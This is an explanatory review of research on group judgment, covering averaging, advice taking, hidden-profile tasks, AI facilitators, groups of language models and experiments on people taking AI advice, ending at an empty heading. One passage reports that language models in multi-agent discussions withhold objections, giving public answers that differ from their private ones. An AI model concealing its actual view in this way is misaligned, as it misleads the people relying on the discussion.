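Averaging people's estimates is more accurate than the average judge when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, and no less accurate when they don't. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, call the first case "bracketing". Suppose two people estimate a distance that is actually 400 km. If they guess 380 and 440, their errors average 30 km, but the average of their guesses is 410, which is only 10 km off. If they guess 420 and 440, the average is 430, and its error of 30 km equals their average error. Many of Larrick and Soll's participants wrongly believed that averaging could do no better than the average judge.

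How much people gain from advice depends on how they use it. The table shows how much of a judge's error variance (the average squared error) remains if the judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth.

| What the judge does | Error variance left |
|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 100% |
| Moves 30% of the way toward it every time | 58% |
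| Moves 39% of the way every time | 52% |
| Averages every time | 50% |
| Adopts it outright on 39% of questions and ignores it on the rest | 100% |

A judge who moved 39% of the way toward the advice every time would get nearly all of the benefit of averaging. But a judge who adopts some advice outright and ignores the rest can have the same average weight and gain nothing, because each final answer is still one person's guess. Real judges do some of both. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009) in which judges chose one estimate and ignored the other in close to half of the cases, and averaged the two in only about a fifth. In the rest, they presumably gave the two estimates unequal weights.

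Choosing one person's estimate over averaging makes more sense when one person is much more accurate than the other. In Bednarik and Schultze's model, the ideal weight of advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A judge whose variance is three times the advisor's should move 75% of the way to the advisor's estimate. It follows that a plain average is more accurate than the better person alone only if the weaker person's variance is less than three times as large (a typical error less than about 1.7 times as large). This resembles the threshold in the Bahrami experiments, below which a weaker partner made the pair less accurate than its better member.

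To weight two estimates by ability, a judge must know how their own ability compares with the advisor's. Bednarik and Schultze consider judges who overrate their relative ability by a factor of three. If the advisor is equally good, such a judge would move only 25% of the way toward the advisor's estimate and keep 62.5% of the original variance, compared with 50% for a plain average. Averaging is the safer rule when there is no reliable record of who is better.

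### Seeing everyone else's answers

The same logic suggests that people should gain from seeing many estimates at once. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 people in groups of 12. They estimated facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and then had chances to revise. Depending on the question, they saw all their group's estimates, only the average, or nothing.

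Seeing other people's estimates made the groups' estimates less diverse without making them collectively more accurate. As the estimates converged, the truth tended to end up near the edge of their range, so someone consulting the group would have seen agreement around a wrong answer. Participants also became more confident, but no more accurate.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) reanalysed the data on a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving as equally large changes. Among people who saw every estimate in their group, the spread of answers shrank by about a third while the centre did not move. People who saw only the average also converged, but on higher values, because a few very large guesses had inflated the average. People who saw nothing between their two answers did not change significantly as a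 group, so answering twice does not by itself explain the convergence.

Madirolas and de Polavieja found that a group's estimate could be more accurate when it was based on the people who barely changed their answers after seeing others' estimates. The Italian border is 734 km long. The whole crowd's central estimate was 302 km, while the estimate based on these people was 714 km. Selecting people by their stated confidence did not improve accuracy. The researchers developed the method on the same data they used to demonstrate it, so it needs testing on new questions.

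Social influence sometimes helps. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that its effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and on how equally people influence one another. Everyone counts equally toward the group's average before people interact, but a talkative or stubborn person may count for more afterwards.

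Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Their average is exactly right. If one person's guess instead has a third of the influence on the group's answer, and the average of all five has the other two thirds, the answer gets worse unless that person guessed 100.

If the guesses are instead 50, 60, 80, 110 and 700, the guess of 700 raises the average to 200. Extra influence for any of the other four people then moves the average closer to the true value of 100. Extra influence for the person who guessed 700 increases the error from 100 to 267.

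People's guesses about quantities often have a long upper tail. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four published experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. The better a long-tailed curve fitted a group's first estimates, the more likely the group was to improve after interacting. Groups with more equal influence made smaller errors on questions where a bell curve fitted the estimates better, while groups with less equal influence made smaller errors where a long-tailed curve fitted better. Part of this analysis assumes that interaction always makes influence less equal.

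Giving influence to someone at random can make an improvement more likely, but it cannot reduce the average error. In the example with the guess of 700, the average error across the five possible leaders is still 100, because the error is so large when the person who guessed 700 leads. Errors did fall in the reanalysed groups with long-tailed estimates, so the people who made wild guesses probably had less influence than the rest.

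Groups seem to discount very high guesses. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean* (Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues, 2018), participants privately guessed the number of sweets in a jar, then agreed on an answer in groups of three after a free discussion. The groups' answers were closest to the geometric mean of their members' private guesses, which gives very high values less influence than the ordinary average does. For guesses of 100, 100 and 800, the ordinary average is 333 but the geometric mean is 200.

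The group's answer after discussion was closer to the truth than the private guess for 96 of 147 participants, but it was no more accurate than the geometric mean of the private guesses. When the participants answered alone again afterwards, only 76 did better than they had at first.

### When one person with the right answer can win

Discussion helps a group far more when someone can show that an answer is right, which is hard to do when the group is guessing how many sweets are in a jar. In one version of the Wason selection task, a logic problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose A and 4, but the answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind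 the 4 could.

*Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) reports that only 10 to 20% of people solve the task alone, compared with around 70% of groups. Voting could not produce this result, because a majority of five such people answering independently would be right only 1 to 6% of the time. If a single correct member could always persuade the rest, groups of five would be right 41 to 67% of the time. A success rate of around 70% suggests that correct members nearly always prevail, and that some groups may work out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

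Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". The psychologist Patrick Laughlin explained it by how demonstrable the answer is. For an answer to be demonstrable, the group's members need a shared system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Richardson and Keil (2022), in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, describe demonstrability as a matter of degree, with mathematics at one end and matters of taste at the other.

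Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups solve reasoning problems through argument or by deferring to their most confident member, who may also be the one who is right. They gave individuals written arguments against their answers, with nothing to indicate how confident the arguer was. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (a high correction rate), and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one (a loss rate close to zero). In face-to-face groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

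The benefit of discussion extends to large groups. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière had 1,958 people answer questions individually and then discuss them in large groups. On logical and mathematical problems, discussion improved both the individual answers and the answer from combining them. On factual questions, it improved individual answers, and the combined answer either improved or stayed about as accurate.

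### Small discussion groups against a large crowd

Few questions outside mathematics have answers that anyone can prove on the spot, but people can still give reasons for their estimates. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at a live event to answer general-knowledge questions alone. The participants then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to some of the same questions. The researchers could analyse only the 280 groups (1,400 people) that returned complete data, according to Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 1,400 individual answers.

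Those four groups contained only 20 people, but they did better than the crowd of 1,400. Averaging cannot remove an error that the whole crowd shares, such as a tendency to underestimate large numbers, so the groups' discussions must have corrected some error of this kind.

When asked how they had reached their answers, the groups most often said that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together" (WBGO, 2018). In a follow-up that Stafford describes in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, researchers tested one form of reasoning by telling some groups to break an estimate into smaller steps, for example by estimating a building's height from its number of floors and the height of each floor. These groups' errors were about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller than those of other groups. Individuals who used the method alone were less accurate than these groups, even when the researchers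 averaged the individuals' answers.

Dezecache and colleagues (2022) and others have since replicated the basic result in other settings. WBGO cautions that the original paper contained only two studies, one of them small, and that both used general-knowledge questions. The missing data are also a concern, because groups that handed in complete answers may have been more careful than the rest.

Discussion also has effects whether or not it improves accuracy. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* (Navajas, Armand and colleagues, 2022), 650 students estimated the prices of paintings and discussed some of them in groups of five for two minutes each. The researchers had not invited anyone with substantial training in art. After the discussions, group members' estimates were closer together and their confidence was higher. Groups whose members had disagreed most at the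 start converged the most. The study did not examine whether the new estimates were more accurate, and the students could not tell whether they were.

### What an exchange needs in order to help

Private first answers matter because a pair that starts talking at once considers fewer possibilities. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2017) compared pairs who made separate estimates before talking with pairs who did not. Without separate estimates, discussion made the pairs significantly less accurate, regardless of the type of question. After separate estimates, discussion did about as well as averaging on questions with a naturally limited range, such as percentages. Discussion was particularly good at eliminating extremely large errors, which are a greater risk on questions without an upper limit.

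Talking too soon may also make a pair harder to correct. Medical Xpress (2012) reports an experiment in which Minson and Mueller had 252 people estimate nine quantities about the United States, alone or in pairs after discussion. Everyone then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. The pairs were more confident than the individuals and gave less weight to the outside estimates, which eliminated the pairs' advantage.

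Schultze and colleagues objected that pairs should give outsiders less weight, because a joint estimate already combines two opinions. If those opinions are independent and everyone is equally accurate, the ideal weight for one outside estimate is a third rather than a half. Minson and Mueller replied that their pairs had not first committed to individual estimates, so the joint answer did not contain two independent opinions.

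One drawback of answering first is that people who already hold an opinion gain less than they could from the opinions of others (Yaniv and colleagues, 2012). They give those opinions about the same total weight whether they see two or eight. A private estimate preserves independent information, but a person who has just defended an answer may not be the best one to use it.

People also need to exchange reasons, not just verdicts. In Solomon Asch's experiment, which Bang and Frith recount, a student had to say which of several lines matched a reference line. Seven actors posing as fellow students first announced the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them about 40% of the time, although they privately knew the right answer. Anyone could check the answer by looking, but participants heard only the others' choices and no arguments for them. The card problem produced the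 opposite result because a lone correct member could explain why the majority was wrong.

Discussion works best between people of similar ability, partly because people are bad at accounting for differences in ability. Bang and Frith describe an "equality bias", a tendency in small groups to give everyone's opinion the same weight regardless of competence. Group members also match one another's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

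Suppose one partner is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If each states that figure as their confidence, they can follow the better partner whenever they disagree and be right 80% of the time. If their stated confidence converges at 70%, they can no longer use it to tell whom to follow, and settling disagreements by coin toss would make them right only 70% of the time. When partners are equally able, matching confidence does less harm and can even help, because it stops the naturally more assertive one from winning every disagreement.

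Finally, someone has to be able to check the answer, or at least the steps leading to it. Otherwise, discussion can strengthen whatever most members thought at the start. Bang and Frith cite juries as an example of this "group polarization", since jurors tend to shift toward harsher or more lenient verdicts after deliberating.

People seem to understand this difference from an early age. Richardson and Keil asked adults and children aged 7 to 10 whether to consult a group of five who would talk together or a crowd who would answer separately. For puzzles such as Sudoku, all ages preferred the discussion group, even when the crowd numbered 50. For questions that reasoning could not settle, such as the world's most popular fruit, adults and older children preferred the crowd.

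## Experiments on pooling information that is spread across a group

In many decisions, each person knows something that the others don't, unlike when people guess the number of sweets in a jar they can all see. One member of a hiring committee may have worked with a candidate, while another has read the candidate's publications. Discussion can then combine what they know as well as settle differences of judgment.

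### How a hidden profile works

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study how well groups pool information. In this task, members can identify the best option only by sharing facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985) give the example of three people choosing between options A and B in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

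| Member | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 to 3 for B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 to 3 for B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 to 3 for B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | 7 to 4 for A |

All three members start out preferring B, so B would win a vote unanimously. If they pool their facts, A wins.

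Stasser and Titus ran a larger version with students, who met in groups of four to choose a student body president from three fictional candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything about the candidates, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points, although the group together had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had told members that the others might have information they lacked.

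Discussion did not correct the slant in what people had read. In the groups with divided information, 23% of members preferred A before the discussion and 19% after it. Each of the seven groups that chose A had at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

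### Why groups dwell on what everyone knows

Part of the explanation is probability. A fact that everyone knows comes up if any member mentions it, while a fact that only one member knows comes up only if that member mentions it. Suppose that each member in the table mentions each fact they know with a probability of 40%. The group hears b1 unless all three members leave it out, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. It hears a2 only 40% of the time. On average, the discussion brings out 3.2 of the seven facts for A and 3.1 of the four facts for B, so A's lead almost disappears. Counting repetitions, B gets an average of 4.8 mentions and A only 3.6.

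A second bias, according to Stasser and Titus, is that people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in the example is B for everyone. After the discussions about student president, members of groups with divided information remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points.

A group may give little weight to a fact even after someone mentions it. If only one member knew the fact beforehand, nobody else can confirm it. Members also discount evidence against the option they first preferred. By one estimate, almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged every relevant fact. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore treats discussing information and processing it as separate tasks, and argues that a group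 must do both thoroughly and without bias to outperform its members.

In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all three members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. This suggests that groups would decide better if someone got them to share more of what only some members know.

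### An AI that runs the discussion

A language model can do that job as a facilitator. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested one in a preregistered experiment, committing to their main analysis in advance. They assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, in which five people had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The full set of 30 facts favoured one city, Eldoron, but each member's share favoured another, Myloria.

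Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message at the start that encouraged everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

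Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Neither the message nor the human facilitator made a reliable difference. But the groups with GPT-4o did not make better choices.

| | Every member contributed a fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One-time message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
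| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment makes a large benefit from GPT-4o unlikely but cannot rule out a gain of a few percentage points.

The middle column shows which city would have won if each group had added up the good and bad points it mentioned. The extra facts that GPT-4o drew out would have raised the share of groups with the right answer only from 60% to 63% by this method. The larger problem was that groups did not follow their own evidence. Among groups without a facilitator, the number that had mentioned enough to identify Eldoron was about twice the number that chose it. Points about Myloria, the early favourite, had 86% more influence on the choice between the two cities than points about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues also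 suggest that time spent sharing facts may have left less time to analyse them.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They had 138 groups of three choose between candidates for a faculty job. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, followed the chat and intervened only when it judged a message would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not have the candidates' ratings either. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

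GPT-5 improved the success rate equally whether it addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. Groups that it addressed as a whole shared an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, significantly more than the 1.7 shared by groups without a facilitator. Groups that received private messages shared 1.9, which is not reliably more than 1.7. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped members take seriously the facts that counted against their first choice. If so, a group can decide better without sharing much more. Alsobay's groups also shared more information but did not make better decisions.

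Several differences between the two experiments could explain why only one facilitator improved decisions. Córdova's participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so anyone who had the facts could prove the answer by counting. Alsobay's participants had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered. Córdova's groups also began with members whose facts favoured different candidates, while everyone in Alsobay's groups had facts favouring Myloria. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that human groups made better decisions when they used a devil's advocate, but predicts that the benefit will be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

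The two experiments also defined success differently. Alsobay and colleagues treated the majority's choice as the group's decision, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the right candidate. GPT-5 made unanimous votes much more common, so some of the improvement may come from groups that would otherwise have backed the right candidate two to one.

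### An AI that holds some of the facts

An AI can also join a group as a member with information of its own. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 81 teams of students meet face to face to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The researchers divided the facts about the candidates into three overlapping shares. Some teams had three people with one share each. Others also had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with all the facts. In the rest, the chatbot took the place of one person and had only that person's share.

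| | Unshared facts mentioned | Teams that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 39% | 28% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 79% | 68% |
| Two people and an AI with one share | 58% | 29% |

Teams of three people chose the right candidate more than twice as often when they worked with an AI that had all the facts. They would have done even better by always following the AI, which recommended that candidate, so the result was augmentation without synergy. The AI added no facts that were new to the group as a whole, and served mainly as a complete summary of what its members knew.

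The condition in which the AI held one share of the information is a better test of pooling, because the AI had facts that the team needed and neither person had. These teams mentioned far more of the unshared facts than the all-human teams did, but they chose correctly no more often. Both success rates were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates.

The AI's recommendation was wrong in these teams because its share of the facts favoured a weaker candidate. Teams rejected that recommendation 59% of the time, but some of them then chose another wrong candidate. The useful response would have been to reject the recommendation but still use the AI's facts. In 86% of teams, the final choice was a candidate whom at least one of the two people had preferred beforehand. All eight teams that chose correctly included someone who had favoured the right candidate from the start.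 Stasser and Titus had seen a similar pattern in human groups.

Zercher and colleagues think mistrust limited how much the AI helped. No teammate could confirm the facts that only the AI had, and these teams questioned its output more often than teams whose AI had all the information. They also rated it less trustworthy (3.21 versus 3.47 on a five-point scale). The researchers had not told either set of teams how much information the AI had, so people had to work out whether an unfamiliar fact was new information or a mistake. This explanation came from exploratory analysis and still needs to be tested directly. The two sets of teams also differed in size, and the study used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

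### Groups made only of language models

Pooling can also fail because an AI does not volunteer or ask for the right facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four models choose between shelters reached by a bridge, a tunnel or a road up a hill. All four know that the shelters beyond the bridge and tunnel are better supplied. Each also knows a fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts make the hill the best choice.

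Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single model with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best groups used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for the same model with all the facts. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so groups of current models may do better.

Longer discussions and larger groups did not solve the problem. On three of the tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups peaked at 23% with 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13% with 20. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in three-member groups but by less than one point in seven-member groups.

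The language models failed mainly because they did not share all their facts, and they usually reached the right answer once the facts were shared. Li and colleagues ran 18 tasks in which every model had to disclose all its facts in its first message, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Human groups seem to have a different weakness, since many of Alsobay's groups mentioned enough facts to identify the right city and still chose another.

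However, they may not weigh those facts evenly. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a language model tended to give more weight to facts labelled as known to more members, much as human groups do. Language models can also withhold objections. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) asks each model for both a private and a public answer to see when the two differ.

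A short procedure recovered most of the lost accuracy without requiring models to disclose everything. For two rounds, each model stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each model summarised the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain. On the same 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

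Asking for a reason against the leading option is milder than making one member a permanent opponent, which had mixed effects. On three tasks, having one such opponent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. But it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, perhaps because the Gemini groups were already sharing their facts well and the opponent disrupted them.

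### What a person and an AI can pool

A person consulting an AI often faces a hidden profile too. The person usually knows the local context, such as what a patient said that morning or how a particular office works, while the AI has broad knowledge, including of rare diseases and research the person has never read. Zercher and colleagues similarly credit people with understanding context and having unspoken know-how, and AI with being able to retrieve and organise large amounts of information.

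Suppose a patient has had a cough for weeks. The doctor knows that the patient recently started keeping pigeons but sees no connection. The AI knows that pigeon droppings can inflame the lungs but doesn't know about the pigeons. An ordinary infection looks most likely from what each knows alone, so they agree on the wrong diagnosis. They can reach the right one only if the doctor mentions a detail that seems irrelevant or the AI asks about pets. Their agreement might discourage them from looking further.

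Ma and colleagues designed discussions that consider one aspect of a decision at a time, which might bring out such details. The 153 participants in their experiment, all of whom had been admitted to a US graduate program, predicted whether a university would accept each of four applicants. The applicants' synthetic profiles listed features such as grades and test scores. A statistical model trained on other such profiles supplied the AI's predictions, and GPT-3.5 generated its side of the conversation.

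Participants used a slider for each feature to show how much it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. After discussing any differences, both they and the AI could revise their figures. The AI's new figure was a weighted average of its original figure and the participant's. The AI's figure had more weight when its prediction was more certain, and the participant's had more weight when the language model rated their argument as stronger. For example, if the AI's figure for an applicant's grades was +13 percentage points, the participant's was −5, and both had equal weight, the AI would move to +4.

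This process brought out knowledge that the AI lacked. In a pilot study, about a third of participants' 226 statements drew on their own experience or beliefs instead of the admissions data. But those beliefs may be wrong, and GPT-3.5 rated arguments on qualities such as clarity and logic, which a mistaken argument can also have.

Participants who deliberated were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who received ordinary advice. The ordinary-advice group answered, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and answered again. The deliberating group was not significantly more accurate than a third group that worked without AI, so the experiment does not establish augmentation.

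Deliberation improved on ordinary advice by reducing overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who deliberated gave the same final answer as the AI 47% of the time, compared with 65% under ordinary advice. When the AI was right, participants who deliberated gave a different answer 32% of the time, compared with 29%, which is not a reliable difference. Resisting the AI improved accuracy because it was wrong on half of these cases, which were chosen to be hard.

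Deliberation's advantage over ordinary advice would probably be smaller on ordinary cases, where the AI was right 80% of the time. If participants overrelied and underrelied on the AI at the same rates as before, they would be right about 65% of the time with deliberation and 64% with ordinary advice. Ordinary advice would be better once the AI's accuracy exceeded about 86%.

It is also unclear how much the conversation itself contributed. The deliberating participants had judged each feature separately before they saw the AI's view, while those who received ordinary advice had only made an overall prediction. Working through the features could have made people more willing to reject the AI's answer even without discussion. Because the person and the AI saw the same applicant profile, the experiment did not test whether they would discover a decisive fact that only one of them had.

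## Experiments in which people receive AI advice without discussion

In most experiments on people working with an AI, the AI gives advice and the two don't discuss it. Discussion takes more time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves on advice alone.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison slightly favors working alone, because chance can inflate the higher solo score.

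The figure of −0.23 averages two opposite results. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). The experiments with bird pictures and fake hotel reviews fit this pattern. Results also depended on the type of task, with losses when the task was choosing among set options (g = −0.27) and a gain small enough to be due to chance when it was creating content such as text or images (g = 0.19). Adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's output made no reliable difference.

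The losses reappear in a newer pool of experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse these experiments, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The combination of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023, which would be consistent with losses shrinking as AI improves.

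The newer synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20. The pool includes any task that a person and a generative AI did together, not only advice, and it mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. The researchers checked the agents' work on samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

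In the newer pool, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed tentatively higher synergy. Without it, people have little chance to find out where the AI tends to fail. Both findings compare experiments that differ in many other ways, so controlled tests are needed to establish what causes synergy.

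### Why people leave good advice unused

A person who knew how reliable an AI was and weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, examined why people fall short of this standard. They paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, participants could search the web and saw a probability that it was true, which the researchers had derived from GPT-4o and calibrated against the correct answers.

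Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI put the probability at 50%, and so gave no guidance, participants were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's probability with what they had found out themselves, and concluded that this underreliance came from participants giving their own information too much weight, while giving the AI about the right weight. Of the statements participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. In an earlier study, Agarwal and others had instead attributed underreliance to underconfidence in the AI, so the cause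 may vary with the task. People also hold on to their own view when they have more than one AI to consult. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants who saw two AI recommendations still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight.

Advice also reduced effort, with participants spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. Some of this reduction is sensible, since a reliable answer leaves less to check. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort made participants' own information only slightly less accurate.

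In a second stage, 2,000 other people judged statements under five arrangements. In two of them, the AI decided alone whenever its probability was roughly below a third or above two thirds.

| Who decides | What the person sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The person, always | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| The person, always | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The person, always | One of three rough probability levels | 72.5% |
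| The AI when confident, otherwise the person | Only the average probability for such statements | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The last arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, a small but reliable synergy. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for their statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

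Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a statistical rule that used both the person's probability and the AI's. It was 75.3%, so combining the two numbers better could hardly have improved on dividing up the work. To do much better, a discussion would have to bring out information that neither number reflected.

People may add less as AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, supplied the probabilities, the best arrangement would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

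### When advice removes doubt

The fact-checkers trusted their own evidence too much, but people who have little evidence can trust the AI too much. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. They were asked about details chosen because online text rarely mentions them, so the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

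In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The share of questions they declined also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

In another of the experiments, which also measured confidence, access to the AI raised participants' average confidence rating from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Under these stakes, participants with AI advice gave an average confidence rating of 73.5 but were right 17% of the time. If the ratings are taken as percentages, answering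 made sense given what they believed.

Financial stakes made participants somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI less often and gave more correct answers. In the later experiments, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, they declined 7 to 8% of the questions instead of 1 to 2%, but people who faced the same stakes without an AI declined roughly 40%.

These experiments used deliberately wrong advice, so they cannot show how much harm AI does in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models were often right on most of the questions, although all the ones they checked failed on the hardest. If the AI were reliable, it would be an improvement for people to answer more questions. The danger is that people seem to give an answer because they have one, and they can do this with a fluent wrong answer as easily as with a right one.

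People's confidence can also shift when the AI states its own. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and stated an average confidence of about 80%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

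While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence. It stayed closer after they stopped working with it, although their accuracy had not changed. This happened whether the AI advised the participant, counted as an equal partner or made the decision itself. Telling participants after each answer whether they were right weakened the shift.

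Someone who is right 64% of the time becomes overconfident if their confidence rises from 65% to 80%, but less overconfident if it falls from 95% to 80%. In both cases, the shift reflects the AI's confidence rather than the person's ability. Models of confidence sharing rely on confidence to indicate who is more likely to be right, and the shift makes it a less reliable indicator, as happens when people match each other's confidence. Everyone in the experiment worked with the AI in the middle stage, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have drifted through practice alone.

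### What explanations add

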